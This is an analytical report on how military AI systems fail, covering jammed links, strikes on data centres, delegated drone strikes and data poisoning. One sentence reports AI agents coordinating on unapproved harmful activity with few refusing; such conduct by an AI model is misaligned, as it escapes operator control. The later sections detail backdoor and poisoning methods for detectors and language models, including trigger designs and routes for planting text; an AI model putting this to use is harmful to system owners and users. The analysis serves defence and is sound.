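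*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, whereas a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably in every identical one. Human operators therefore offer some protection against widespread failure, but less when they defer to the same software. In March 2003 a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, the system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator approved the shot. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", so the operator was hardly an independent check on the software. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a similar misidentification could now be hidden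 in a model's weights, the values set during training. Every post running the model would then be liable to repeat it.

Copies of a model can also go wrong in the same way without an enemy causing it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few of the agents refused. The agents could communicate, so some may have followed others rather than failing from a common cause.

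### Four questions for ranking failures

Engineers can rank failures using failure mode and effects analysis, which US military procedures described as early as 1949. They go through a system part by part and score each possible failure by its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect. They typically assume that only one thing fails at a time and that all the inputs are normal. A network attack breaks both assumptions. It also makes the likelihood score much less meaningful, because the enemy can influence when the failure happens.

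Under these conditions, AI failures are better judged by how many units share the cause, whether anyone notices, whether the enemy can trigger the failure, and how long recovery takes.

Two similar failures of US Navy drone boats differed in how long the boats were out of action. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that three months earlier, more than a dozen boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their instructions and idled. In both cases, many boats failed from a shared cause and everyone noticed at once. But crews were still towing the Lattice boats to shore at nine the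 next morning, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. No enemy triggered either failure, though one might well try to cut a satellite link.

Recovery time matters even more when a faulty weapon keeps operating. Scharre compares two weapons that could use the same sensor and software to find radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that crashes into its target, can search for a radar by itself for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target, and its operators may have no way to recall the drones already in the air.

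Whether anyone notices an AI failure depends largely on whether they can check the output. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that if software identifies a tank, a person can check the sensor data. Nobody can check a plan or a judgement of the enemy's intentions in the same way beforehand. The outcome may not show whether the software was right either, because the best available plan can still fail.

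The table applies the four questions to the main ways of attacking military AI. The answers are judgements about typical cases. In the row on data poisoning, a backdoor is a behaviour planted through the training data that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

| Failure | How many units share the cause? | Does anyone notice? | Can the enemy trigger it? | How long does recovery take? |
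|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of link | All units that depend on the link | Almost always, and quickly | Yes, if jammers or missiles can reach it | Minutes or hours if jamming stops or a backup exists, longer if equipment is destroyed |
| Data poisoning | All units running the trained model | Often not until it does harm | Yes with a backdoor, otherwise only loosely | Days to months, to find the bad data, retrain and retest |
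| Sensor deception | Units observing the decoy, or many more if one trick fools a shared model | Sometimes, if another sensor or a person disagrees | Yes, by choosing what the sensors see | Minutes for one target, weeks if the model needs retraining |
| Corrupted advice | Every headquarters using the same assessment, and the units it commands | Often not, because there may be nothing to check it against | Partly, since the enemy can feed in false reports but can't be sure what advice will result | Hours or days to correct the assessment, though some decisions can't be reversed |

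By these questions, a backdoor in a widely shared model is the most dangerous failure. The average error rate is also worst at revealing this failure, because a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on any test that doesn't include the trigger. Corrupted advice comes second, but it would come first at a headquarters that commands a whole theatre, where one bad decision affects every unit. Sensor deception is third, unless the same trick works everywhere. Loss of link comes last because the victims know about it and can start to respond, though it is probably the easiest and most common of the four attacks.

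This order could change depending on which kind of AI militaries adopt first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the US military can soon transform itself with AI, especially in physical autonomous systems. If those systems arrive slowly, most shared faults in the next few years will be in headquarters software such as Maven, and corrupted advice will deserve more attention than failing drone fleets.

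### Where the argument is weaker

A network can also add robustness. Suppose the jammed step in the kill chain has a second route for its data, and each route works half the time, independently of the other. At least one route then works 75 per cent of the time, which raises the whole chain's success rate from 41 per cent to 61. A third route raises it to 71, not far below the original 77. Starlink has similar redundancy, because an attacker would have to disable a great many of its nearly 10,000 satellites to cut off service. That redundancy did not help in the August 2025 outage, which affected the whole network at once. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, still thinks the benefits of a cheap and widely available service outweigh the risk, Marine Link reports.

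Networks also allow cross-checks. If three sensors are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. A drone working alone has nothing to compare its picture with, so a silent failure could last longer. Engineers can also use the connections that spread a fault to repair it. They can correct a shared model once and send the new version to every unit, whereas 100 different models would need 100 corrections.

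Cross-checks can be worthwhile even when errors are far from independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked AI agents to write many versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. The gain was smaller in an experiment that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes, where a vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed.

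Neither experiment had an opponent choosing the cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure. An attacker who finds such an input can defeat the vote too. A force can make this harder by choosing models that differ in the right ways, but when Tieman and Markou did so, a five-model vote gave only about a tenth fewer wrong answers.

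The attacker also can't be sure that an attack will work. It probably can't test a backdoor on the real system without risking discovery, and the defender may have retrained the model since the attacker last examined it, or replaced it, as the Pentagon did with Maven's language model. An attack tuned to the old model would then lose at least some of its value. Even a successful attack may not work for long. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay critical of NATO's dependence on networked warfare, notes how quickly both sides in Ukraine adapt to each other's methods. An attacker may therefore save its best method for a single important day. Such attacks would then be rarer, but the defender may have no experience of the method when it is used.

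The most serious objection is that ordinary unreliability may cause more losses than any attack. Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. In *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, Panter and Falcone (2022) argue that worry about cyberattacks distracts navies from more basic problems. They cite IBM's uncrewed research ship *Mayflower*, whose sensors and machine learning worked flawlessly across the Atlantic, but whose first attempt was ended by a metal coupling on the generator and whose second had trouble with electrical power. *Machine Failing* (2024) connects military accidents to flaws in how forces buy and develop software. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements.

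How much this objection matters depends on the kind of war. Suppose a fleet of 100 drones flies 100 missions, and ordinary faults spoil 5 per cent of the flights. The fleet loses 500 flights to faults, but would lose only 100 to a single attack that stopped every drone for one mission. In a long war of attrition, the ordinary faults would matter more, and the average error rate would be a good guide. If the war is instead decided in a single day, such as the day an invasion fleet crosses a strait, commanders could tolerate losing five drones to ordinary faults but not all 100 to an attack.

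Failures caused by the enemy may be hard to tell from ordinary faults. A crew whose boats stall every week will probably treat a stall caused by the enemy as one more glitch and lose time looking for the wrong cause.

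## Cutting links and overloading computing

Losing a link is easy to notice, but the damage can spread unnoticed to other parts of the network. How far it spreads depends mostly on where the AI model runs.

### What happens when the link goes

Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the jamming reaches the drone's antenna 100 times stronger than the operator's commands. Jammers are often near whatever they protect, so control tends to fail on the final approach, when the operator most needs it. The drone's video travels to the operator's antenna, which may be too far from the jammer to be affected, so the operator can still receive a clear picture from a drone that no longer responds.

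If the jammer does cut the video, the missile launcher's last reported position stays on the map at headquarters and becomes less useful every minute. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 2 km of that position after three minutes and within 4 km after six, so doubling the delay quadruples the area to search, from about 13 square kilometres to 50. Fusion software can widen its estimate to allow for this if each report includes the time of the observation. If one program drops the time, the next will keep ranking weapons against a position the launcher may have left. The crew at the ground station knows that the link is down, but the officer choosing the weapon may not.

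A unit that loses contact also stops receiving model updates. *Engines of war* describes Zvook, a Ukrainian system that recognises drones by their sound. Its developers can train it to recognise a new type with a week of data. A listening post that can't download the new version will keep missing the new drone, even though its equipment still works.

Flooding a processor with false signals leaves the link working but delays the answers. If software can check ten possible targets a minute and an average of eight arrive each minute at random intervals, standard queueing theory puts the average time from arrival to answer at half a minute. (The formula is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number the software can handle per minute and λ is the number that arrive, and it assumes that checking times also vary randomly.) If an enemy's false signals raise arrivals to 9.9 a minute, an increase of less than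 a quarter, the average time rises to ten minutes, which is 20 times as long. Above ten arrivals a minute, the queue keeps growing. At 12 a minute, the backlog after an hour is 120 items and a new report waits 12 minutes.

Some parts of the system are easier to flood than others. Many image-recognition models do the same amount of calculation on every frame, however many decoys it contains. The load grows later, when fusion software compares new detections with the objects it is already tracking. Fifty detections and fifty tracked objects make 2,500 possible pairs, and 500 of each make 250,000. Good software skips most of those pairs, but a human reviewer still has to check each label. An analyst who needs 20 seconds per label can confirm 180 an hour.

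*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with experts, who also thought that people were the most vulnerable part of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power last. There seem to be no published measurements of an enemy overloading a military AI system, so the "soft" attack on computing described in *PLA Daily* remains largely theoretical. The nearest evidence comes from US Navy tests with drone boats and flying drones off California in April 2025, which involved no enemy. Starlink, the communications link, struggled to carry the data needed to control many vehicles at once, according to a Navy safety report described by Marine Link.

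### Three places for the model

A model in a distant data centre can be large, and engineers can correct it for everyone at once, but it needs the most bandwidth. A drone that sends video elsewhere for analysis might need five megabits a second, while one that analyses the video on board and sends only a label and a position might need a thousand bits a second. Jamming that slows a link without cutting it can therefore make the remote model unusable while short reports still get through. If the data centre goes down, all users lose the model at once unless a copy is running elsewhere.

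A model that runs on the drone itself keeps working without the link. Kunertova describes drones that find their position without satellite navigation by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. But the computer has to fit the drone's limits on size, weight and power, so the model is usually smaller and easier to overload. More seriously, the drone carries on when it shouldn't. If headquarters learns two minutes after the link fails that the truck the drone is targeting belongs to a hospital, it can't tell the drone.

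A group of machines that must coordinate can also become less effective when it loses contact, even if every machine is undamaged. Ten drones that share out ten targets by radio can cover all ten. If they lose contact and each picks a target at random, they will cover about 6.5 on average, because some will pick the same one. Assigning the targets before launch prevents this, but if the enemy then shoots down three drones, the other seven won't know which targets to take over. A jammer may also split the group into halves that each treat the other as lost. Both halves then attack the most important targets and leave the rest.

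One remedy is a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for the others. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes Russian Shahed attack drones that pass data from one to the next until it reaches the control point. The operator can still steer a drone that has lost its own connection if its neighbours can relay the signal. This makes the group harder to jam, but Russia has to fly many drones with the right modems at once.

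### Russian jamming in Ukraine

Russian officers had tried to calculate how much disruption would be enough. Thomas (2019), in *Connecting GPS Interference with Russia’s A2AD Concept*, summarises their articles in the journal *Military Thought*. One officer estimated in 2016 that blocking 40 to 60 per cent of an advancing enemy's information channels would halve its advantage in forces, for example from 6:1 to 3:1. A 2017 article graded the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.7 the enemy loses command of its troops, between 0.4 and 0.7 it loses command from time to time, and between 0.2 and 0.4 its messages are reduced but it keeps command. Nothing in Thomas's account suggests that these planning figures came from measurements in battle.

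Russian electronic warfare underwhelmed in the invasion of February 2022, the Australian defence magazine ADBR wrote that April, even though all of the army's specialist brigades appeared to be taking part. Most Ukrainian mobile phone networks kept working, and Ukraine's Bayraktar drones kept flying by satellite navigation. One likely reason is that jamming would have disrupted Russia's own communications, since many of its units lacked modern radios and seem to have relied on civilian phones and unencrypted shortwave. Ukraine also had American radios that largely resisted jamming. Russia's best-known success against satellite communications was a hack of ground equipment belonging to the American company Viasat, which also cut off some German wind turbines. ADBR was relying on social media and sources in Ukraine early in the war, so its explanations are informed guesses.

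Jamming became much more effective once the front settled. *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, mostly used against drones. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. That figure covers losses from every cause, though people often quote it as losses from jamming alone.

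The hit rate of the GMLRS, an American rocket that combines satellite and inertial navigation, fell in a similar way. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave to RUSI. Nearly 70 per cent of the rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 per cent in 2025. Russian air defences shot down some of the rockets, so jamming doesn't explain the whole decline here either.

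*Engines of war* cites a RUSI estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots fly using an onboard camera, fail to reach their targets. The rate depends partly on the pilot's skill. Ukraine can bear such losses because the drones are cheap and its industry aimed to build 4.5 million drones of all kinds in 2025, according to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*. A force with a few hundred expensive drones could not sustain that rate of loss.

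Both armies looked for links that the other couldn't jam. A fibre-optic drone receives its commands through a thin glass cable that it unwinds behind it, so radio jammers can't block them. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but the pilot stays in control until impact. Some of these drones lie beside a road and wait for a truck. The Molniya is a cheap Russian drone made partly of plywood and foam. The Institute for the Study of War found that, after Russian developers added fibre-optic control and target acquisition systems to it, Russia used it in the summer and autumn of 2025 against vehicles 20 to 50 km behind the front.

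Russia then began fitting Molniya drones with Starlink terminals late in 2025. By January 2026 its pilots were hitting moving vehicles on a highway far behind the front, and the drones could reach up to 100 km. Ukraine's defence minister said that drones with these terminals resisted jamming. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX restricted the service to registered terminals. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, dates it to 5 February, the day the minister announced that Russian terminals no longer worked in Ukraine.

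Soon after the block, a Ukrainian brigade spokesperson in the Zaporizhzhia area reported fewer Russian assaults and drone flights, and a Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a substitute. According to The Insider's *No connection*, Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. The timing suggests that the block helped, but much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, and an offensive's success has many causes. Russia adapted by dropping more glide bombs in the south, and it kept steering Shaheds through mesh networks.

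When AI runs over a commercial network, the owner's decision to cut off access may be as dangerous as a jammer. According to Marine Link, Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had cut off Ukrainian troops' Starlink access during an earlier attempt to retake territory.

Russia and Ukraine have both used more than jamming to break each other's links. By August 2025 Russia was systematically using drones to hunt Ukrainian jammers, radars, command posts and drone pilots, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. Justin Bronk, a RUSI researcher, told Forces News that Russia has the best counter-drone capabilities in the world, though these include guns and missiles as well as jammers.

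Onboard guidance has spread more slowly than its publicity suggests. Russia began fitting some Shahed-type drones with AI components, cameras and radio modems around June 2025. That month the Institute for the Study of War published a report, cited by Kunertova, titled "The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet". Reliable public figures on how often self-guided drones hit the right target are still scarce, so it is hard to say how much autonomy has done to defeat jamming.

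### Strikes on relay sites and data centres

Iran attacked American communications links with explosives. In the 12-day war of June 2025, it destroyed a radome (a dome that protects an antenna) used for secure communications at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, The Durango Herald reports. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the next war, strikes on the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain destroyed two satellite communications terminals, Good Morning America reported, based on satellite images. The Space Review identifies them as a type that carried large amounts of data for the US military in nearly real time. A *New York Times* analysis, summarised by Business Today (2026), found that strikes in four Gulf countries appeared to target American forces' ability to communicate and coordinate.

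Iran and its allies had hit at least nine radar sites by the third week, according to Good Morning America. The *Washington Post* counted at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at US bases by early May, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That total includes hangars, barracks and fuel depots, so it doesn't measure damage to the network.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones also hit data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because of its suspected support for the US military. The US military did run some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks (Kahn,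 2026). It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

Cloud companies protect customers against accidents by dividing a region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a fire in one leaves the others running. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual redundancy failed because several sites suffered physical damage at the same time. Accidental fires rarely start in two zones at once, but an enemy with enough drones can easily hit both. An attacker may not need to hit the computers, since large data centres depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open.

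Recovery took far longer than it does after jamming. On 15 September, more than six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was still offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data that they could still copy. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. AWS had already moved its operations out, in early April according to Morales (2026), in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, so a further hit would have gained Iran little.

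None of this visibly paralysed the American campaign, which still struck about 340 targets a day over its first 38 days. The military's important work may have been running elsewhere, or may have been moved quickly. Iran was also much weaker than the United States, and China could fire many more missiles at the equivalent sites in the western Pacific. That threat complicates the Pentagon's wish to put computers in the regions where it expects to fight. A data centre near the fighting has shorter links for an enemy to jam but is within range of more of the enemy's missiles. A distant one is safer from missiles but may depend on undersea cables, which Kunertova's experts listed among the likeliest targets.

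### Who decides when nobody can call

Armies were losing contact with their units long before they had drones, and many responded by delegating decisions. In mission command, which grew out of Prussian practice about 150 years ago, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to machines. They argue that the more familiar standard, "meaningful human control", is based on the assumption that machines have little autonomy and people manage them closely, and that it will hold forces back as autonomy improves.

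The case for delegating strike decisions to software is strongest when the drone would otherwise be lost. Suppose jamming cuts the links to 60 of 100 drones before they can attack. The targeting software chooses wrongly once in 20 times, and a human supervisor catches four in five of those errors. If a person must approve each strike, 40 drones attack and, on average, 0.4 of them hit the wrong target. If the other 60 can continue alone, all 100 attack, and the expected number of wrong targets rises to 3.4. Delegation therefore adds 60 attacks and three expected mistakes. Many commanders would accept that against warships in open sea, where there may be few civilians to hit, but over a city those three mistakes could hit three apartment blocks.

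Delegation can also protect people, because a pilot who has to stay on the radio can be found and killed. Russian drones hunt pilots for that reason. Supervision over a bad link may also be worth less than it seems, because an operator who approves a strike based on a frozen image can check very little.

The case against starts from what mission command requires of the subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues list mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative among its principles, and concede that machines meet several of the principles in some contexts but not in others. A lieutenant who reaches the warehouse and finds a school bus beside the launcher can work out that the commander wouldn't want the strike, even if the order never mentioned buses. Whether a model would do so depends on its training, and nobody can be sure in advance. The lieutenant is also answerable for the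 decision afterwards. Monitoring progress, one of the four functions of mission command, needs the link that has failed.

Running the same model on every drone makes the problem worse. 100 drones may all misread an order in the same way, where a hundred lieutenants would misread it in different ways, and the supervisor who might have stopped the drones after the first mistake is out of contact. The figure of 3.4 errors is an average, and a shared fault could produce 60 on a single occasion. An enemy can choose when that happens, because if a force's drones switch to autonomous attack when they lose contact, whoever controls the jammer decides when human supervision ends and can prepare decoys for that moment.

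The case for narrow delegation is much stronger than the case for broad delegation. Letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, within a small area and a few minutes, leaves little time for the situation to change. If the drone can search for new targets for hours after losing contact, most of the benefit of human supervision is lost. Planned fallback modes can set limits on targets, area and time before launch. Fibre-optic control avoids the need to delegate at ranges of a few tens of kilometres, which is probably one reason it has spread so fast. Cables cannot reach across an ocean, so a drone that loses its link there must either continue without human control or abandon the attack.

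## Poisoning the data that models learn from and consult

A drone that has lost its link acts on what its model learned before launch. If an enemy has corrupted the training data (data poisoning), cutting the link also shuts out the people who might have noticed the problem. An enemy can also leave the model unchanged and corrupt the records it consults.

### Where a military model's data comes from

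Suppose an army wants software that finds missile launchers in drone video. It probably has too few labelled pictures of launchers to train a model from scratch, so its developers start with a model that someone else trained on a large public collection of photographs. Civilian developers do this routinely. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write that military developers are adopting this practice because working without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

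Anyone who can put a picture online has some chance of getting it into a public dataset. Some datasets contain only web addresses, so an attacker can buy an address and change what later users download from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that demonstrated this attack. Whoever uploads a pretrained model can also tamper with it directly, and an army that uses the model then inherits the fault without seeing the data it was trained on.

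The developers next add pictures of their own, and people have to draw a box around each launcher and label it. If contractors do this work, one dishonest or careless labeller could mislabel hundreds of pictures.

Some training images come from drones and satellites that watch the enemy, who can poison these images without access to anyone's computers. If the enemy keeps its launchers under the same striped netting for years of peacetime, the model may learn to recognize them by the stripes. Crews can then remove the netting on the first day of the war, and the model may miss the launchers.

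Developers retrain the model whenever the enemy's equipment changes. Zvook, the Ukrainian system that recognises drones by sound, can learn a new type from a week of data, which leaves little time to check that data. An insider could add bad examples at this stage, and the enemy could do the same by controlling what the sensors record.

The finished model also uses records it never trained on, such as maps, target lists and intelligence reports. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Maven's sources include social media and data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal data. The military has little control over what either supplies.

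In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) lists states, criminals, business competitors and insiders among those who could plausibly attack one stage or another. Attackers may not need to break into a protected system if they can leave corrupted material where a future system will collect it.

### Four ways to corrupt it

In dirty-label poisoning, an attacker gives training examples false labels. For example, if enough pictures of launchers are labeled "fuel truck", a model trained on them will classify launchers as fuel trucks. The attacker must be able to change the labels, and anyone who compares a picture with its label can see the mistake.

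In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct and alters the images, usually too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker needs access only to the raw data. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a simple version that uses a public American dataset of radar images of military vehicles. The researchers added noise to the background of the training images, varied the noise by vehicle type, and left the vehicles untouched. The trained model scored 99.86 per cent on test images with the same kind of noise but 82.18 per cent on clean ones, because it had partly learned to recognise the backgrounds. An army that took its training and test images from the same poisoned source would see only the higher figure.

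To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add training pictures of launchers with a small square painted on the side, all labelled "fuel truck". The model learns to treat the square as a trigger and mistakes any launcher that carries it for a fuel truck. It still recognises ordinary launchers and passes its tests, and the crews can paint the square on their launchers when the war starts. An attacker can also plant a backdoor using correct labels.

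An enemy can corrupt the records that a finished system looks up without interfering with its training. The map that still showed the Minab school as part of a military base was probably an honest mistake, but an enemy who could edit such a map could cause the same kind of strike on purpose. A false entry takes effect the next time the software reads it, and testing the model won't reveal the problem because the model is sound. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, calls it almost a cliché that platforms such as Maven are only as good as their inputs. Once somebody finds the error, though, they can correct a record quickly, without the retraining that a corrupted model would need.

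One operation can corrupt both training data and records. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked influence operation that has placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may collect that material as training text, and finished systems may look it up. (A decoy, by contrast, fools a sound model through its sensors, and hostile text can also give instructions to an AI agent that reads it.)

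### Poisoned pictures of tanks and trucks

Most research on poisoning image software concerns classifiers, which give each picture a single label. Military software more often needs a detector, which also finds each object and draws a box around it. To test whether poisoning works on military detectors, Liezenga and colleagues gathered 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, with 2,438 labelled objects. They took two pretrained versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and trained them further on these images.

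Without poisoning, the two detectors had F1 scores of 94.2 and 94.9 per cent. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of the detector's reports that are right, and R is recall, the share of real objects that it finds.

The researchers then simulated an attack by pasting a small colourful square into the top left corner of some training images and changing the labels in those images to "military truck". If the backdoor worked, the detector would label anything a military truck when the square was present and behave normally otherwise. They tried nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, in images 320 pixels wide. The table gives the attack success rate for the most successful size in each setting, with the F1 score on clean images in brackets. The success rate is the share of test images with the square that the detector wrongly labelled "military truck".

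| Share of training images poisoned | YOLOv3 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (94.2%) | (94.9%) |
| 20% | Not tested | 10.0% (87.9%) |
| 30% | 28.9% (80.1%) | 39.4% (79.9%) |
| 40% | 52.2% (71.5%) | 49.5% (69.1%) |

These are poor results for an attacker. At 40 per cent poisoning, the backdoor works about half the time, but the F1 score has fallen by more than 20 points, which any test on correctly labelled images would reveal. The table also overstates how well the attack works, because each figure is for the best of nine sizes of square. For YOLOv10 at 30 per cent, the next-best size reached only 24.0 per cent, and a real attacker couldn't try all nine on the victim's detector.

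The detectors also often labelled tanks as military trucks in images without the square, in many cases as often as in images with it. This happened because of the false labels. With 30 per cent of the images poisoned, roughly three tanks in ten were labelled "military truck" during training, and only the square indicated which ones. A square 10 pixels wide covers 0.1 per cent of the image, and the largest covers only 2.4 per cent. The square was also in a corner, where a detector relying mainly on the tank's features might make little use of it. A detector that misses the square learns to label some tanks as trucks, including in clean images.

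The attack success rate alone therefore doesn't measure how well the backdoor worked. If the detector labels 39 of 100 tanks as trucks whether or not the square is present, the square has no effect, and the attacker has only made the detector worse in general. Liezenga and colleagues leave open how much of the effect came from the square, and suspect that the false labels caused most of it.

The dataset was small, its objects were unusually large in the frame, and most of the pictures were taken from the ground, whereas a drone's camera points down. The original version of the attack, BadDet, did better on everyday photographs. With 30 per cent of the images poisoned, it succeeded 48.5 per cent of the time on one standard dataset and 75.7 per cent on another.

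### Two hundred and fifty documents

A month after the TNO study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a much more worrying result for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the finished model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

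The backdoor took hold in models of every size when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 weren't enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. People had usually described such attacks by the share that an attacker controls, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. The share also mattered little when the researchers gave existing models further training, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

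The two studies differ greatly in the share of data poisoned, but much less in the number of poisoned items. The TNO attack needed 30 or 40 per cent of the data and the other almost none, but 30 per cent of the TNO dataset is at most 437 images, which isn't very different from 250 documents. The TNO researchers never tested a few hundred poisoned images in a dataset of hundreds of thousands. The number of poisoned items can't explain everything, though, because BadDet did worse on the larger of its two everyday datasets.

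Another difference is that the language models were trained from scratch on the poisoned dataset, whereas the TNO detectors had already been pretrained on photographs. The trigger phrase also came directly before the gibberish in text that the language model was learning to predict word by word, which makes the connection far easier to learn than one between a tank and a square in the corner of a picture.

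The goal was also much easier, because the model only had to produce gibberish, which takes no judgement and which the victim would notice at once. A detector with a useful backdoor must keep finding and labelling everything correctly except when the trigger appears. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complicated, such as a policy for stealing data.

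Finally, the two success measures aren't comparable, because a rise in perplexity can't be converted into a percentage of misidentified tanks. Perplexity, the measure Souly and colleagues used, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and their successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

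### What later experiments added

Experiments in 2026 mostly support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies with the task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a success rate of about 91 per cent from only 90 poisoned examples, in models given further training for a narrow task, with the length of the input as the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), which covers hidden misuse of software tools by AI agents, reports 161 training runs with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow much with the amount of clean data, and 250 examples aren't enough for every purpose.

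Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 images of digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When the researchers put the patch on other digits, which the classifier had seen only with correct labels, it classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Before the addition, either the digit's shape or the patch could explain the false label. The added images ruled out the digit's shape, leaving the patch as the explanation.

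An army might therefore test a supplier's data by training a trial model on it alone and find nothing wrong, yet the same data could still produce a backdoor once mixed with the army's own clean pictures. The same effect suggests that the TNO attack might have worked better in a larger dataset, where more clean pictures of tanks would help the model learn that the square was what mattered, and there would be less damage to reveal the attack. Nobody seems to have tried this with military images.

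An attacker still has to get the poisoned text into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would get through. About 3.4 per cent of the web pages they sampled had comments, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. At those rates, about 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a dataset. The researchers consider that feasible with automated commenting. They also found that using AI to rewrite training text removes gibberish but keeps about two thirds of the false claims, so the attack in the 250-document study would be one of the easier ones to filter out.

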